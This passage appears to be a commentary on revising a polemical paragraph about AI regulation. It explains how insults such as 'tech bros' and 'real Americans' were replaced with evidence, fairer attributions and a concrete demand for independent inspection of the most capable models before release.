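| Congress must stand up to the billionaires. | Congress should ban the release of the most capable models until independent inspectors have tested them. |

The phrase "tech bros" condemns a kind of person, and "they know it" accuses them without evidence. The signed warning provides evidence that readers can look up. It also makes mentioning children unnecessary, since extinction would include them.

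In the next sentence, "their AI" makes the whole industry sound responsible for something that happened at OpenAI. Naming the company is fairer to everyone else, though it is harsher on OpenAI.

The claim about accelerationists cannot be proven of all of them, and many sincerely expect AI to save lives. The revision replaces their supposed motive with a financial incentive. Someone who wants AI developed quickly can accept the revised sentence without giving up that view.

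The phrase "anyone with a brain" insults undecided readers, who are the paragraph's most important audience. The revised sentence applies a rule they already know from aviation and medicine, where companies do not certify their own products without outside checks.

The phrase "real Americans" implies that anyone who disagrees is not a real American. The revision relies on the October 2026 Navigator poll and mentions both parties so that readers in either one can see that people like them agree.

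The original ending is a call for courage that doesn't propose a particular law. The demand in the revised ending is much tougher, since it would stop a company from selling its product, and it is specific enough that a legislator would know what to draft.

An opponent of inspection could make the same kind of edit, changing "Doomers want to hand the future to China" to "If American companies have to wait for inspectors and Chinese companies don't, China may take the lead." The writer of the revised paragraph would then have to answer an argument about China instead of just objecting to the word "doomer".
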